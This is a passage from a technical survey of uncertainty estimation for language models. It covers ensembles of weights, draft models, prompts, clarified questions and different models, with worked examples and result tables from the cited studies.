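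A separate small model has its own features, so it can disagree with the large one even where their last layers would not. Software that serves large models often already keeps such a model in memory for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them in one pass.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use several drafts to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*. Let q₁ … q_K be the drafts' predictions for the next token, q̄ their average and p the target's posterior predictive. Their estimate is the average divergence of the drafts from p, which splits exactly into two parts:

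(1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ p) = (1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The first term on the right, which they call the variance term, is the mutual information among the drafts. The other, the bias term, measures how far the average draft is from the target.

Suppose two drafts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and the target gives 0.6. The variance term is 0.05 bits and the bias term is 0.13 bits, so the estimate is 0.18 bits. If every plausible version of the target gave 0.6, its true epistemic uncertainty would be zero, but the estimate would still be 0.18 bits. Most of that comes from the difference between the small draft models and the large target model.

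Park and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and six 3-billion-weight models as drafts. They had no real posterior to compare with, so they made a substitute by adding low-rank random noise to the target's weights, producing three noisy versions of the target. They trained the drafts to imitate these versions, each on a separate part of the data to keep them diverse. They also trained another model to imitate the average prediction of the noisy targets and used it in place of p.

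| Drafts | Error against the simulated uncertainty (RMSE) | Rank correlation with it | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
| Trained on separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 | 0.784 |

Training the drafts brought the estimate much closer to the simulated uncertainty and lowered ECE from 0.076 to 0.058, measured after a classifier had converted the scores into probabilities. But it did not help find wrong answers, possibly because a draft trained on the target's outputs also learns the target's mistakes, so the two agree on them. Another possible reason is that noise added to a model's weights is a poor measure of the gaps in the model's knowledge, in which case matching the simulated uncertainty more closely wouldn't help.

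For comparison, Park and colleagues ran TokUR, which makes three passes through noisy versions of the 8B target, and got an AUROC of 0.782. They claim that their own method adds negligible computation, but this assumes the drafts are already running, and speculative decoding often uses only one. By their count, six 3B drafts and one target pass take 1.08 times as much computation as TokUR, though another of their tables gives 0.75. Six 1B drafts take 0.58 times as much as TokUR, with an AUROC of 0.778. Neither comparison includes the entropy of the target's own token predictions, which is available from its ordinary pass, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from the drafts.

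## Combining members over a whole generated answer

Researchers have tested most of these methods on questions with a few listed options, where averaging the members' probabilities is simple. A generated answer isn't limited to a short list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible answers of ten tokens. A model can compute the probability of any one of them, but computing all of them is infeasible.

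### Two ways to average

Sequence averaging computes each member's probability for the whole answer and then averages over the members:

p_seq(y | x) = (1/N) Σₙ Πₜ p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x, θₙ)

Here y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position t. This is the ordinary posterior predictive, in which a single setting of the weights writes the whole answer. Token averaging instead averages the members at every position and multiplies the averages:

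p_tok(y | x) = Πₜ (1/N) Σₙ p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x, θₙ)

Suppose one member gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the second token, given the first, the same probability. Another member gives both tokens 0.1. Their probabilities for the whole answer are 0.81 and 0.01, so the sequence average is 0.41. Token averaging gives each token 0.5, so the whole answer gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The gap arises because the first token is evidence about which member predicts better. The confident member gave it nine times the probability that the other did, so by Bayes' rule its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The reweighted prediction for the second token is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying this by the first token's probability of 0.5 gives 0.41, which equals the sequence average.

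Sequence averaging can be used when generating text one token at a time, because the reweighting above only requires a running total of each member's log-probability. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can't be, and uses token averaging, which amounts to drawing fresh weights for every token.

A better reason to avoid sequence averaging is that the weights become lopsided in long texts. If one member's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.05 per token, after 200 tokens its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the other's, and the average is almost entirely that member's prediction. Sequence averaging also can't give a text more probability than its best member does. If one member gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both give the answer 0.09, and so does the sequence average. Token averaging gives it 0.25, because the members do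 well on different tokens.

Malinin and Gales (*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, 2020) compared the two methods on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognisers, all trained from scratch. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Task | Measure | One model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
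| English to German | BLEU | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| English to French | BLEU | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Speech, clean recordings | Word error rate | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Speech, harder recordings | Word error rate | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

Token averaging did better in every comparison, though only slightly on translation. Malinin and Gales suspect that it suits beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial answers at each step, but they say the reason remains unclear. The uneven weights may be part of the reason. Ensembles of four to six translation models, or two or three speech recognisers, gave most of the benefit.

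### Entropy and disagreement over sequences

The split into total uncertainty, average member entropy and mutual information still holds for whole answers, but each term now sums over an astronomical number of them. The chain rule makes the sum manageable:

H(y) = Σₜ E[ H(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ]

The entropy of an answer is the entropy of its first token, plus the expected entropy of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the next token is x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1, and after B the next token is certain. The first token contributes 1 bit and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.47 bits, for a total of 1.23 bits.

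Malinin and Gales estimate the entropy of the distribution over whole answers from sampled answers in two ways. One takes the negative log-probability of each sampled answer, which is 1.15 bits for "A x", 4.32 for "A y" and 1 for B. The other adds up the entropies of the token distributions along the answer, which gives 1.47 bits for either A answer and 1 for B. Both average 1.23 bits over many samples, but the entropy version varies less from one sampled answer to another.

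Mutual information is harder to estimate because its definition averages over answers generated by each member separately, while an ensemble that generates jointly produces only joint answers. Summing token-level mutual information along a joint answer takes no extra passes, but Malinin and Gales note that the sum doesn't converge to the right value.

Simply adding up the mutual information at each position can greatly overstate the total. If two members give token A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at every position, whatever came before, each position has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Two positions then add up to 1.06 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit limit for two members. After reweighting, the second position contributes only 0.21 bits, and the true total is 0.74. The simple sum, which Zhang and colleagues use, keeps growing with length, while the true value never exceeds 1 bit.

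Malinin and Gales propose reverse mutual information as a way around the sampling problem. It measures how far the members are from the average prediction, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction, so answers from the joint ensemble suffice:

RMI ≈ ln p̄(y) − (1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ(y), averaged over sampled answers

For the answer with member probabilities 0.81 and 0.01, the measure is −0.89 + 2.41 = 1.52. It would be 0 if both members gave the answer a probability of 0.41. Adding the average member entropy to this measure doesn't give the total uncertainty, as it does with mutual information.

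### Dividing by length

Longer answers accumulate more entropy, so Malinin and Gales divide every measure by the number of tokens. Joint probability also shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred have 0.00003. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) therefore compares answers of different lengths using the variance across weights of the mean token probability, rather than of the whole-answer probability.

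That variance also reflects whether token probabilities vary together across members, which separate token scores do not capture. If the probabilities of two tokens each have a standard deviation of 0.1 across members, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 when they move together and 0 when they move in exactly opposite directions. Averaging the two variances gives 0.01 in both cases.

But an answer's length can be a sign of error. Zhang and colleagues add random low-rank noise to the query and key matrices of a trained model, without further training. The unmodified model writes the answer, and the noisy copies only score its tokens. The table gives AUROC for detecting Llama 3.2 1B's wrong solutions on three sets of mathematics problems.

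| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability, per token | 0.690 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| Negative log-probability, summed | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| Total entropy, summed | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Mutual information, per token | 0.660 | 0.616 | 0.621 |
| Mutual information, summed | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.829 |
| Length of the answer alone | 0.657 | 0.763 | 0.787 |

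Most of the success on the two harder sets comes from answer length, presumably because the model writes more on problems it can't solve. Summed mutual information does no better than summed log-probability, which needs only one model and no noise. On Llama 3.1 8B, mutual information was slightly ahead on MATH500 (0.829 against 0.814) and slightly behind on GSM8K (0.783 against 0.800).

Malinin and Gales, in contrast, found it important to normalise by length. A translation's length depends mostly on the source sentence, so it is probably a weaker sign of the translation's quality.

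### Bad answers and unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales tested whether their measures find bad outputs by sorting the outputs by uncertainty, replacing the most uncertain with the correct outputs, and tracking how fast average quality improved. A score of 100 means a perfect ordering and 0 means a random one. The table gives results for token averaging.

| Test set | Log-probability of the answer | Token entropies | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
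|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, clean recordings | 65.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Speech, meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

The ensemble's log-probability for its own answer was best on all four. This score measures total uncertainty without separating its sources, and it did better than the measures of disagreement. Entropies also depend on the probabilities of tokens the model did not generate, which matters more in translation, where many continuations are acceptable.

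Disagreement between members was better than total uncertainty at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. When Malinin and Gales gave the English-to-German models French sentences, the models copied the French to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than on ordinary English, and its AUROC for detecting the French was 0.22 to 0.27, far worse than guessing. Two measures of disagreement, mutual information and reverse mutual information, reached 0.65 and 0.80. For English sentences with the tokens shuffled, total uncertainty reached 0.83 and both measures of disagreement about 0.97. These members started from different random weights, and members that share a pre-trained model would probably disagree less.

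### When members differ only in wording

If one member always answers "It opened in 1931" and another always answers "The bridge opened in 1931", their mutual information over strings is one bit, even though they agree on the date. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that token probabilities mix variation in language with doubt about the meaning. Programs have the same problem, since many different texts can implement one algorithm. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that this also inflates the members' average entropy.

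The remedy is to group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but using the same groups for all members. *CUSP* (2026) combines several models that answer questions about images. It draws a fixed number of answers from each model and uses a language model to group them all by meaning. It then computes each model's entropy over these groups and subtracts the average from the entropy of the pooled answers, which gives mutual information over meanings instead of strings.

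Small samples distort this estimate. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites evidence that the usual approximations to semantic entropy are too low. Estimates of disagreement can instead be too high. If two identical members each answer 1931 or 1932 with equal probability, and we draw one answer from each, the answers differ half the time. When they do, the whole bit of total entropy counts as disagreement, because a single answer per member has no entropy. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true value is 0. Drawing more answers per member reduces the error, but each one requires another generation.

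### Choosing an answer by minimum Bayes risk

Sampled answers can also help a system decide what to output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Kumar and Byrne introduced for machine translation in 2002, samples a set of candidates C and picks the one most similar to the rest:

ŷ = argmax over y′ in C of Σ u(y, y′), summed over y in C

The utility u scores the similarity of two texts. Suppose candidates A, B and C each have a similarity of 1 to themselves, and the similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, and 0.3 between B and C. The total similarities are 1.9 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.4 for C, so the method picks B, even if the model gave C the highest probability. If u is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to a majority vote, which Cong and colleagues used for school mathematics.

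The sum estimates an expected utility under one model. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, replace that model with the posterior predictive, so the candidates come from several settings of the weights. They try three versions:

- Pooling compares every candidate with every other, whichever member wrote it. Four members with 10 candidates each need 40² = 1,600 comparisons.
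- Comparing within members scores each candidate only against others from the same member. Four members with 20 candidates each also need 1,600.
- Token averaging writes the candidates jointly, so 20 candidates need 400.

They fine-tuned adapters on Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2.5 billion weights, using IVON to learn a posterior. The table compares one ordinary adapter, the posterior mean, four samples from one posterior, and the means of four separately trained posteriors. All four columns use the same total number of candidates, and the last two use pooling. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference.

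| Task | Measure | AdamW | Posterior mean | Four samples | Four training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 19.93 | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish to English | BLEU | 14.75 | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-1 | 33.63 | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Dialogue summaries | ROUGE-1 | 46.47 | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions | ROUGE-1 | 67.88 | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |
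| Sentence similarity (lower is better) | Root mean squared error | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.269 |

Sampling from the posterior worked better than using its mean on every task, with no extra training and about the same decoding time. The advantage over ordinary AdamW training is less consistent. On news summaries, four samples scored slightly lower than AdamW on both ROUGE-1 and factual consistency (26.1 against 27.5 for factual consistency). Comparing within four separately trained members raised the factual consistency score to 32.9.

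The samples also came from a very cold posterior. Daheim and colleagues set the effective number of training examples to 10⁹ for sampling because that worked better, although none of these datasets has more than about 206,000 examples. The sampled weights therefore stayed close to the mean. The gains show that small changes to the weights can help in choosing an answer, but they are weak evidence that the posterior had the right width.

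Posterior samples did not help models trained from scratch. On English-to-German translation with beam search, one model scored 27.53 BLEU, four posterior samples scored 27.52, and four separately trained models scored 28.99. On a smaller German-to-English dataset, the scores were 36.07, 35.78 and 38.30. Token averaging over the separately trained models did slightly better than pooling on the smaller dataset, at 38.56, with a quarter of the comparisons. With random sampling instead of beam search, token averaging scored 34.61 and pooling scored 36.03, so the better way to combine members depends on the decoding method.

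Daheim and colleagues attribute much of this to diversity, which they measure as 100 minus the average BLEU between the members' outputs. Translation quality rose with diversity. Samples from the fine-tuned posterior were more diverse than samples from the posterior trained from scratch. Widening the from-scratch posterior made its samples more diverse and could improve the translations, as could combining checkpoints from a single run. The measure counts paraphrases as diversity, so it doesn't show how often members disagreed about the content.

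A system can also use these similarity scores to decide when to abstain. If the candidates barely resemble each other, no answer has a high expected utility, and the system can pass the input to a person. On the German-to-English task, the average similarity across all candidates was a slightly better signal than the score of the chosen answer. With randomly sampled candidates, a single model worked well and ensembles worked better. With beam search, the single model's score gave no useful signal, probably because the candidates were near-copies whether or not the translation was right. Comparing candidates within separately trained members still worked.

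### Keeping members in step

Token averaging has to run every member on the same text and wait for all their predictions before choosing each new token. As with any adapter ensemble, each member also needs its own cache of key and value vectors. Daheim and colleagues note that fitting all the members on one GPU can be hard, and that spreading them over several adds a lot of communication. Token averaging is also impossible through a commercial API that returns only text.

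Members that write separately avoid the waiting, but their texts soon diverge. If two members choose the same next token 90% of the time, they have a 12% chance of still writing the same text after 20 tokens. Once the texts differ, the members' token probabilities can't be averaged directly because they depend on different preceding text. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers requires every member to score every other member's answer, which takes 90 extra passes for ten members with one answer each. These passes are faster than writing, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

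Pooling candidates for minimum Bayes risk decoding doesn't require the scoring step, because the method only compares finished texts. When Daheim and colleagues timed it on restaurant descriptions, four posterior samples took 5,472 seconds to generate the candidates and 408 seconds to compare them. A single model generating the same number of candidates took 5,824 seconds, plus 402 seconds for the comparison.

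## Ensembles of prompts and example sets

Companies that sell access to a language model usually hide its weights, so their customers can't train adapters or turn on dropout. They can still change the text that goes in. A prompt ensemble runs one model, with its weights fixed at θ*, on K versions of the same input and averages the predictions:

p̄(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y | aₖ(x), θ*)

Here aₖ(x) is question x as it appears in prompt k. The entropy split works as before, with prompts in place of weight settings, so the mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the prompt.

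Two early papers on prompt ensembles appeared in 2023. *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues) proposed them as a practical alternative to training and running several large models. *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze) estimated a model's confidence from how much its answers agreed across prompts.

### What disagreement between prompts means

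A prompt for a classification task often contains an instruction, some examples with answers, and the question. An ensemble can vary any of these, and disagreement among its predictions means something different in each case.

If the instruction changes from "Is this comment hateful?" to "Does this comment attack a group?", the model may label some comments differently. Disagreement between the two prompts then suggests that the instruction doesn't define the task precisely enough.

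Worked examples are the closest thing in a prompt to training data. If different sets of examples lead to different answers, the examples in any one prompt aren't enough to determine the answer. But when the examples are independent draws from the same task, their order carries no information about the task, so an answer that changes with the order reflects a quirk of the model.

If paraphrasing a question changes the model's answer, either the paraphrase altered the meaning or the answer depends on how the question is worded.

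Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, found that worked examples behave somewhat like data. With eight different examples, LLaMA-7B reached 95.4% accuracy on SST-2 film reviews, with an ECE of 0.064. When they repeated one example in two different ways, accuracy was 82.0% and 60.7%, and ECE was 0.111 and 0.219, respectively.

Adding examples did not steadily improve calibration, though. On the same dataset, LLaMA-30B had an ECE of 0.083 with no examples, 0.163 with one and 0.080 with eight, while accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.0% and then 96.4%. An ensemble of very short prompts may therefore have badly calibrated members. Temperature scaling helped less than it does for fine-tuned adapters. Even with a separate temperature for each prompt, average ECE for LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2 fell only from 0.099 to 0.077.

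### Varying examples and templates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared these sources of variation using Flan-T5, an older Google model. In a method they call self-ensembling, they varied the worked examples, the template that holds the instruction, or both, and combined the predictions in several ways. One was to average them, and another was to take the highest probability that any prompt gave to each label and rescale the results to add up to 1. If one prompt gives two labels 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.65 and 0.35, while the maximum rule gives 0.60 and 0.40.

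The table gives ECE without fine-tuning on two tasks, sorting political manifestos by topic and rating hate speech.

| What varied | Manifestos, average | Manifestos, maximum | Hate speech, average | Hate speech, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Examples | 0.465 | 0.415 | 0.267 | 0.233 |
| Template | 0.366 | 0.268 | 0.236 | 0.194 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.160 |

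Changing the template improved calibration more than changing the examples did, and the maximum rule improved it more than averaging did. The maximum rule is a heuristic that flattens predictions whenever the prompts disagree, so its success is mostly evidence that the model was overconfident. When both the template and the examples varied, the maximum rule also slightly lowered F1, a measure of classification quality, from 13.0 to 11.2 on manifestos and from 40.1 to 39.7 on hate speech.

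Li and colleagues report that self-ensembling cut mean ECE by 43%, but some of their ECE values can't be right. For SST-2, they give an ECE of 0.907 at 94.7% accuracy. SST-2 has two labels, so a model's confidence in its chosen label is at least 0.5, and the ECE at that accuracy can't exceed about 0.53.

### Perturbed inputs

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar and wrongly answered "no" with a probability of 0.92. Repeated sampling from that prompt would mostly return "no" again. Four paraphrases produced "yes" at 0.83, "no" at 0.97, "yes" at 0.94 and "no" at 0.95. If the remaining probability in each case goes to the other answer, the average for "yes" over all five wordings is 0.39, and the mutual information between wording and answer is 0.59 bits. The ensemble still gives the wrong answer,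 but with a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.92.

SPUQ paraphrases the question, adds meaningless tokens such as extra punctuation, or replaces the system message, the general instruction that precedes a conversation. It can also change the sampling temperature. Its main confidence score compares the original answer y₀ with the answers yᵢ to the altered inputs:

c = Σᵢ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The function s measures text similarity, and wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a poor paraphrase gets less weight. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four new answers match the original, so c is 0.50 with equal weights.

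Gao and colleagues tested five models from the GPT and PaLM 2 families on four question-answering datasets. ECE was 30% to 70% lower than for the baselines, and 50% lower on average. On news summaries, it fell from 0.393 with plain repeated sampling to 0.214 for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. Using more than about five altered inputs helped little.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a better treatment of epistemic uncertainty. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes repeated sampling as capturing mainly aleatoric uncertainty and altered inputs as adding epistemic information. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't establish this, because they also allowed higher sampling temperatures and chose the settings with the lowest ECE on 30 development questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA,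 the chosen temperature was 1.0 or 2.0, up from 0.7. A higher temperature makes answers vary more regardless of what the model knows, so part of the gain may come from correcting overconfidence.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) report a less favorable result in *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*. They ran LLaMA-2-7B-Chat ten times with randomly chosen system prompts and measured how much the probability of its response varied. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, this variance had a correlation of only 0.17 with GPT-4's ratings of the responses. The variance of the token probabilities within a single response, which needs one pass, had a correlation of 0.56. Huang and colleagues suspect that ten passes were too few and call ensembles less practical for this purpose. The variance of a response's probability is also a poor measure of whether the responses agree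 in content.

### Clarified questions

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) detects ambiguous questions by measuring disagreement between a model's answers to clarified versions of each question. Unlike a paraphrase, a clarification narrows the question's meaning. For "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes clarifications that each name a different country. Suppose two clarifications are equally likely and the model gives the correct name for each with probability 1. If the names differ, the mutual information between clarification and answer is one bit, which comes entirely from the question's ambiguity.

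The formula is the same as for an ensemble of weights, but the aleatoric and epistemic terms switch. Here the mutual information counts as aleatoric uncertainty, since more training would not reveal which country the user meant. Hou and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty by the average entropy that remains after clarification. This assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that it departs from the traditional definition.

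They tested the method with GPT-3.5, estimating probabilities from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. The table gives AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones, on 200 questions from AmbigQA and on a set of ambiguous instructions they built.

| Score | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, one prompt | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Five example sets, average entropy per set | 0.536 | not tested |
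| Five example sets, total entropy | 0.554 | not tested |
| Disagreement between model-written clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The gap between the last two rows shows how much the method depends on finding the right clarifications. The ensemble of example sets was hardly better than guessing. Its average entropy per set was 0.13 on both clear and ambiguous questions, and its total entropy was 0.50 on clear questions and 0.41 on ambiguous ones. Subtracting the average from the total gives the disagreement between example sets, which was higher on clear questions (0.37) than on ambiguous ones (0.28).

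Hou and colleagues also used total entropy to detect wrong answers, this time with questions rephrased by the model. On the factual questions of Natural Questions, AUROC was 0.638 for semantic entropy with one prompt, 0.697 for five example sets and 0.723 for rephrased questions. Asking the model for its confidence gave 0.704. On the school mathematics of GSM8K, the three entropy scores were between 0.882 and 0.897. Each dataset had only 200 questions, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance. The test did not score disagreement separately.

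### Rephrased instructions for robots

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applied prompt ensembles to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models it studied represent movements as tokens, so the average probability of the chosen tokens can serve as an estimate of whether the task will succeed. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and the robot model computed a confidence for each before the robot moved. The robot followed the original instruction, and the average of the 20 confidences served only to predict whether it would succeed.

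They tested this on simulated tasks, with 500 trials per set of tasks. For OpenVLA, an open robot-control model, ECE fell by up to about 40%, and the result did not depend much on which rephrasings they used. Three other models improved less, and the usual ECE rose slightly for one of them, MolmoAct. NLL fell in every case, but generally by less than ECE.

Zollo and Zemel treat the wording as a source of noise that averaging can reduce, a more modest claim than that the ensemble samples from a posterior. There may also be a simpler explanation: the models had been fine-tuned on these tasks, so unfamiliar wording may lower their confidence on all trials. That would improve the ECE of an overconfident model without making its confidence better at predicting which trials will fail.

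### Are prompts samples from a posterior?

Bayesian Prompt Ensembles take the comparison with a posterior literally. As *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes it, the method starts with several prompts that have the same meaning and learns a weight wₖ for each from a small labeled validation set. One term of the objective rewards prompts that predict the right answers, and an entropy term keeps the weights spread out. Writing Lₖ for the log-likelihood of the right answers under prompt k, this amounts to maximizing

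Σₖ wₖLₖ − Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ

with weights that add up to 1. The solution is

wₖ = exp(Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probability on every listed prompt, so the weights are an exact posterior over those prompts, with the model's parameters held fixed. Suppose one of two prompts gives the right answers a log-probability that is higher by 0.05 on average. Its weight is 0.92 after 50 validation questions and almost exactly 1 after 400. By then the ensemble is effectively a single prompt, and the disagreement has vanished even though the model has learned no new facts.

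*Textual Bayes*, a 2026 conference paper, also treats prompts as parameters and uses a small training set for Bayesian inference over them. Earlier, in *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, Shen, Ghosh and colleagues learned a distribution over soft prompts, which are vectors used in place of words.

The prior in such a scheme is a probability distribution over texts, which is hard to choose sensibly. A list of five prompts gives zero probability to every other wording. When another language model writes the paraphrases, the distribution it samples from acts as the prior. SPUQ and the robot experiment don't reweight the prompts by how well they predict known answers, so their paraphrases are at best samples from a prior over wordings.

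A more basic problem is that every term in the average uses the same weights θ*. Suppose a model's training text never included the year a small bridge opened. The model might spread its probability over many years in the same way under every wording, which gives high total entropy but zero mutual information. Or it might confuse the bridge with a famous one and give 1937 a probability of 0.95 under every wording, which makes both low. Separately pre-trained models might give different years, but paraphrasing the prompt can't add a fact that is missing from the weights.

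GPT-3 probably had the relevant facts in the Jay-Z example, because some wordings produced the right answer. Disagreement between paraphrases is therefore better evidence of unreliable recall or reasoning than of missing knowledge, and agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

Worked examples are a partial exception because they can add information, but the disagreement between predictions from different example sets also has the wrong scale. Suppose the task is to learn a single average from 100 labeled examples, each with noise of variance 1. Estimates from random sets of eight examples have a variance of about 0.12, while the estimate from all 100 has a variance of 0.01. Even if the model used its examples perfectly, the variance between prompts would overstate the uncertainty of someone who has all 100 examples by a factor of about twelve.

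### What the extra prompts cost

Prompt ensembles need no training or stored adapters, and they can work with services that return only text. Their main expense is input tokens. Suppose the instruction and eight examples take up 950 tokens, the question 50 and each answer 20. Sampling ten answers from one prompt uses 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens if the service processes the prompt only once. Ten prompts with different examples use 10,000 input tokens and the same number of output tokens. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the ensemble costs 5.5 times as much as sampling from one prompt.

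Paraphrasing only the question takes less computation when the question comes last, because the software can reuse its work on the 950 tokens that all the prompts share. That leaves only about 1,450 input tokens to process. SPUQ needs one more call to write all the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues point out that the calls for answers can run in parallel, so the delay need not grow with the number of calls.

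Input clarification requires generating more output. Sampling ten answers for each of five clarified questions produces 50 answers, and the method also needs model calls to write the clarifications and to group the answers by meaning.

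## Disagreement among different language models

Models from different developers can differ in the facts they learned, unlike an ensemble of prompts, which uses a single model. The developers used different data, starting weights and training methods, so their models should share fewer mistakes than two adapters on one base model. In the earlier bridge example, one model answers 1937 under every wording. If other models mostly answer 1931, their disagreement suggests a possible error that more sampling from the first model could not reveal.

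These models are not samples from a posterior, because they have no common training data, architecture or prior.

### A score that needs only text

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of several others, using a similarity function that runs from 0 to 1. Self-similarity is the average similarity between the tested model's own answers. Cross-model similarity is the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. The scores are

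aleatoric = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic = self-similarity − cross-model similarity

total = aleatoric + epistemic = 1 − cross-model similarity

In the bridge example, let the similarity between two answers be 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. The tested model always answers 1937, so its self-similarity is 1 and its aleatoric score is 0. If one of four other models also answers 1937 and the other three answer 1931, the cross-model similarity is 0.25, and the epistemic and total scores are both 0.75.

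Self-similarity cancels in the sum, so the total score is the average distance from the other models' answers. Unlike mutual information, the epistemic score can be negative. Suppose the tested model answers 1931 with probability 0.6 and 1937 with probability 0.4, so its self-similarity is 0.52. If every other model always answers 1931, the cross-model similarity is 0.60, and the epistemic score is −0.08.

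Hamidieh and colleagues derive the epistemic score as a distance from an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Nobody has such a model, so they use a set of real models instead and assume that the average of those models' answer distributions is the true distribution. When most of these models make the same mistake, the assumption fails and a model that repeats the mistake gets a low score.

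### Results with equal numbers of answers

Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tested each model in turn, comparing the aleatoric score from ten of its answers with the total score from two answers by each of the five models, so both methods used ten answers per question. The similarity function was the cosine between sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent meaning. A 70-billion-weight Llama model judged which answers were right.

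The table shows results averaged over the five tested models. The last two columns give accuracy when the system declines to answer the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty.

| Task | AUROC, aleatoric | AUROC, epistemic | AUROC, total | Accuracy, aleatoric | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
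| German-to-English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| QASPER (scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
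| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

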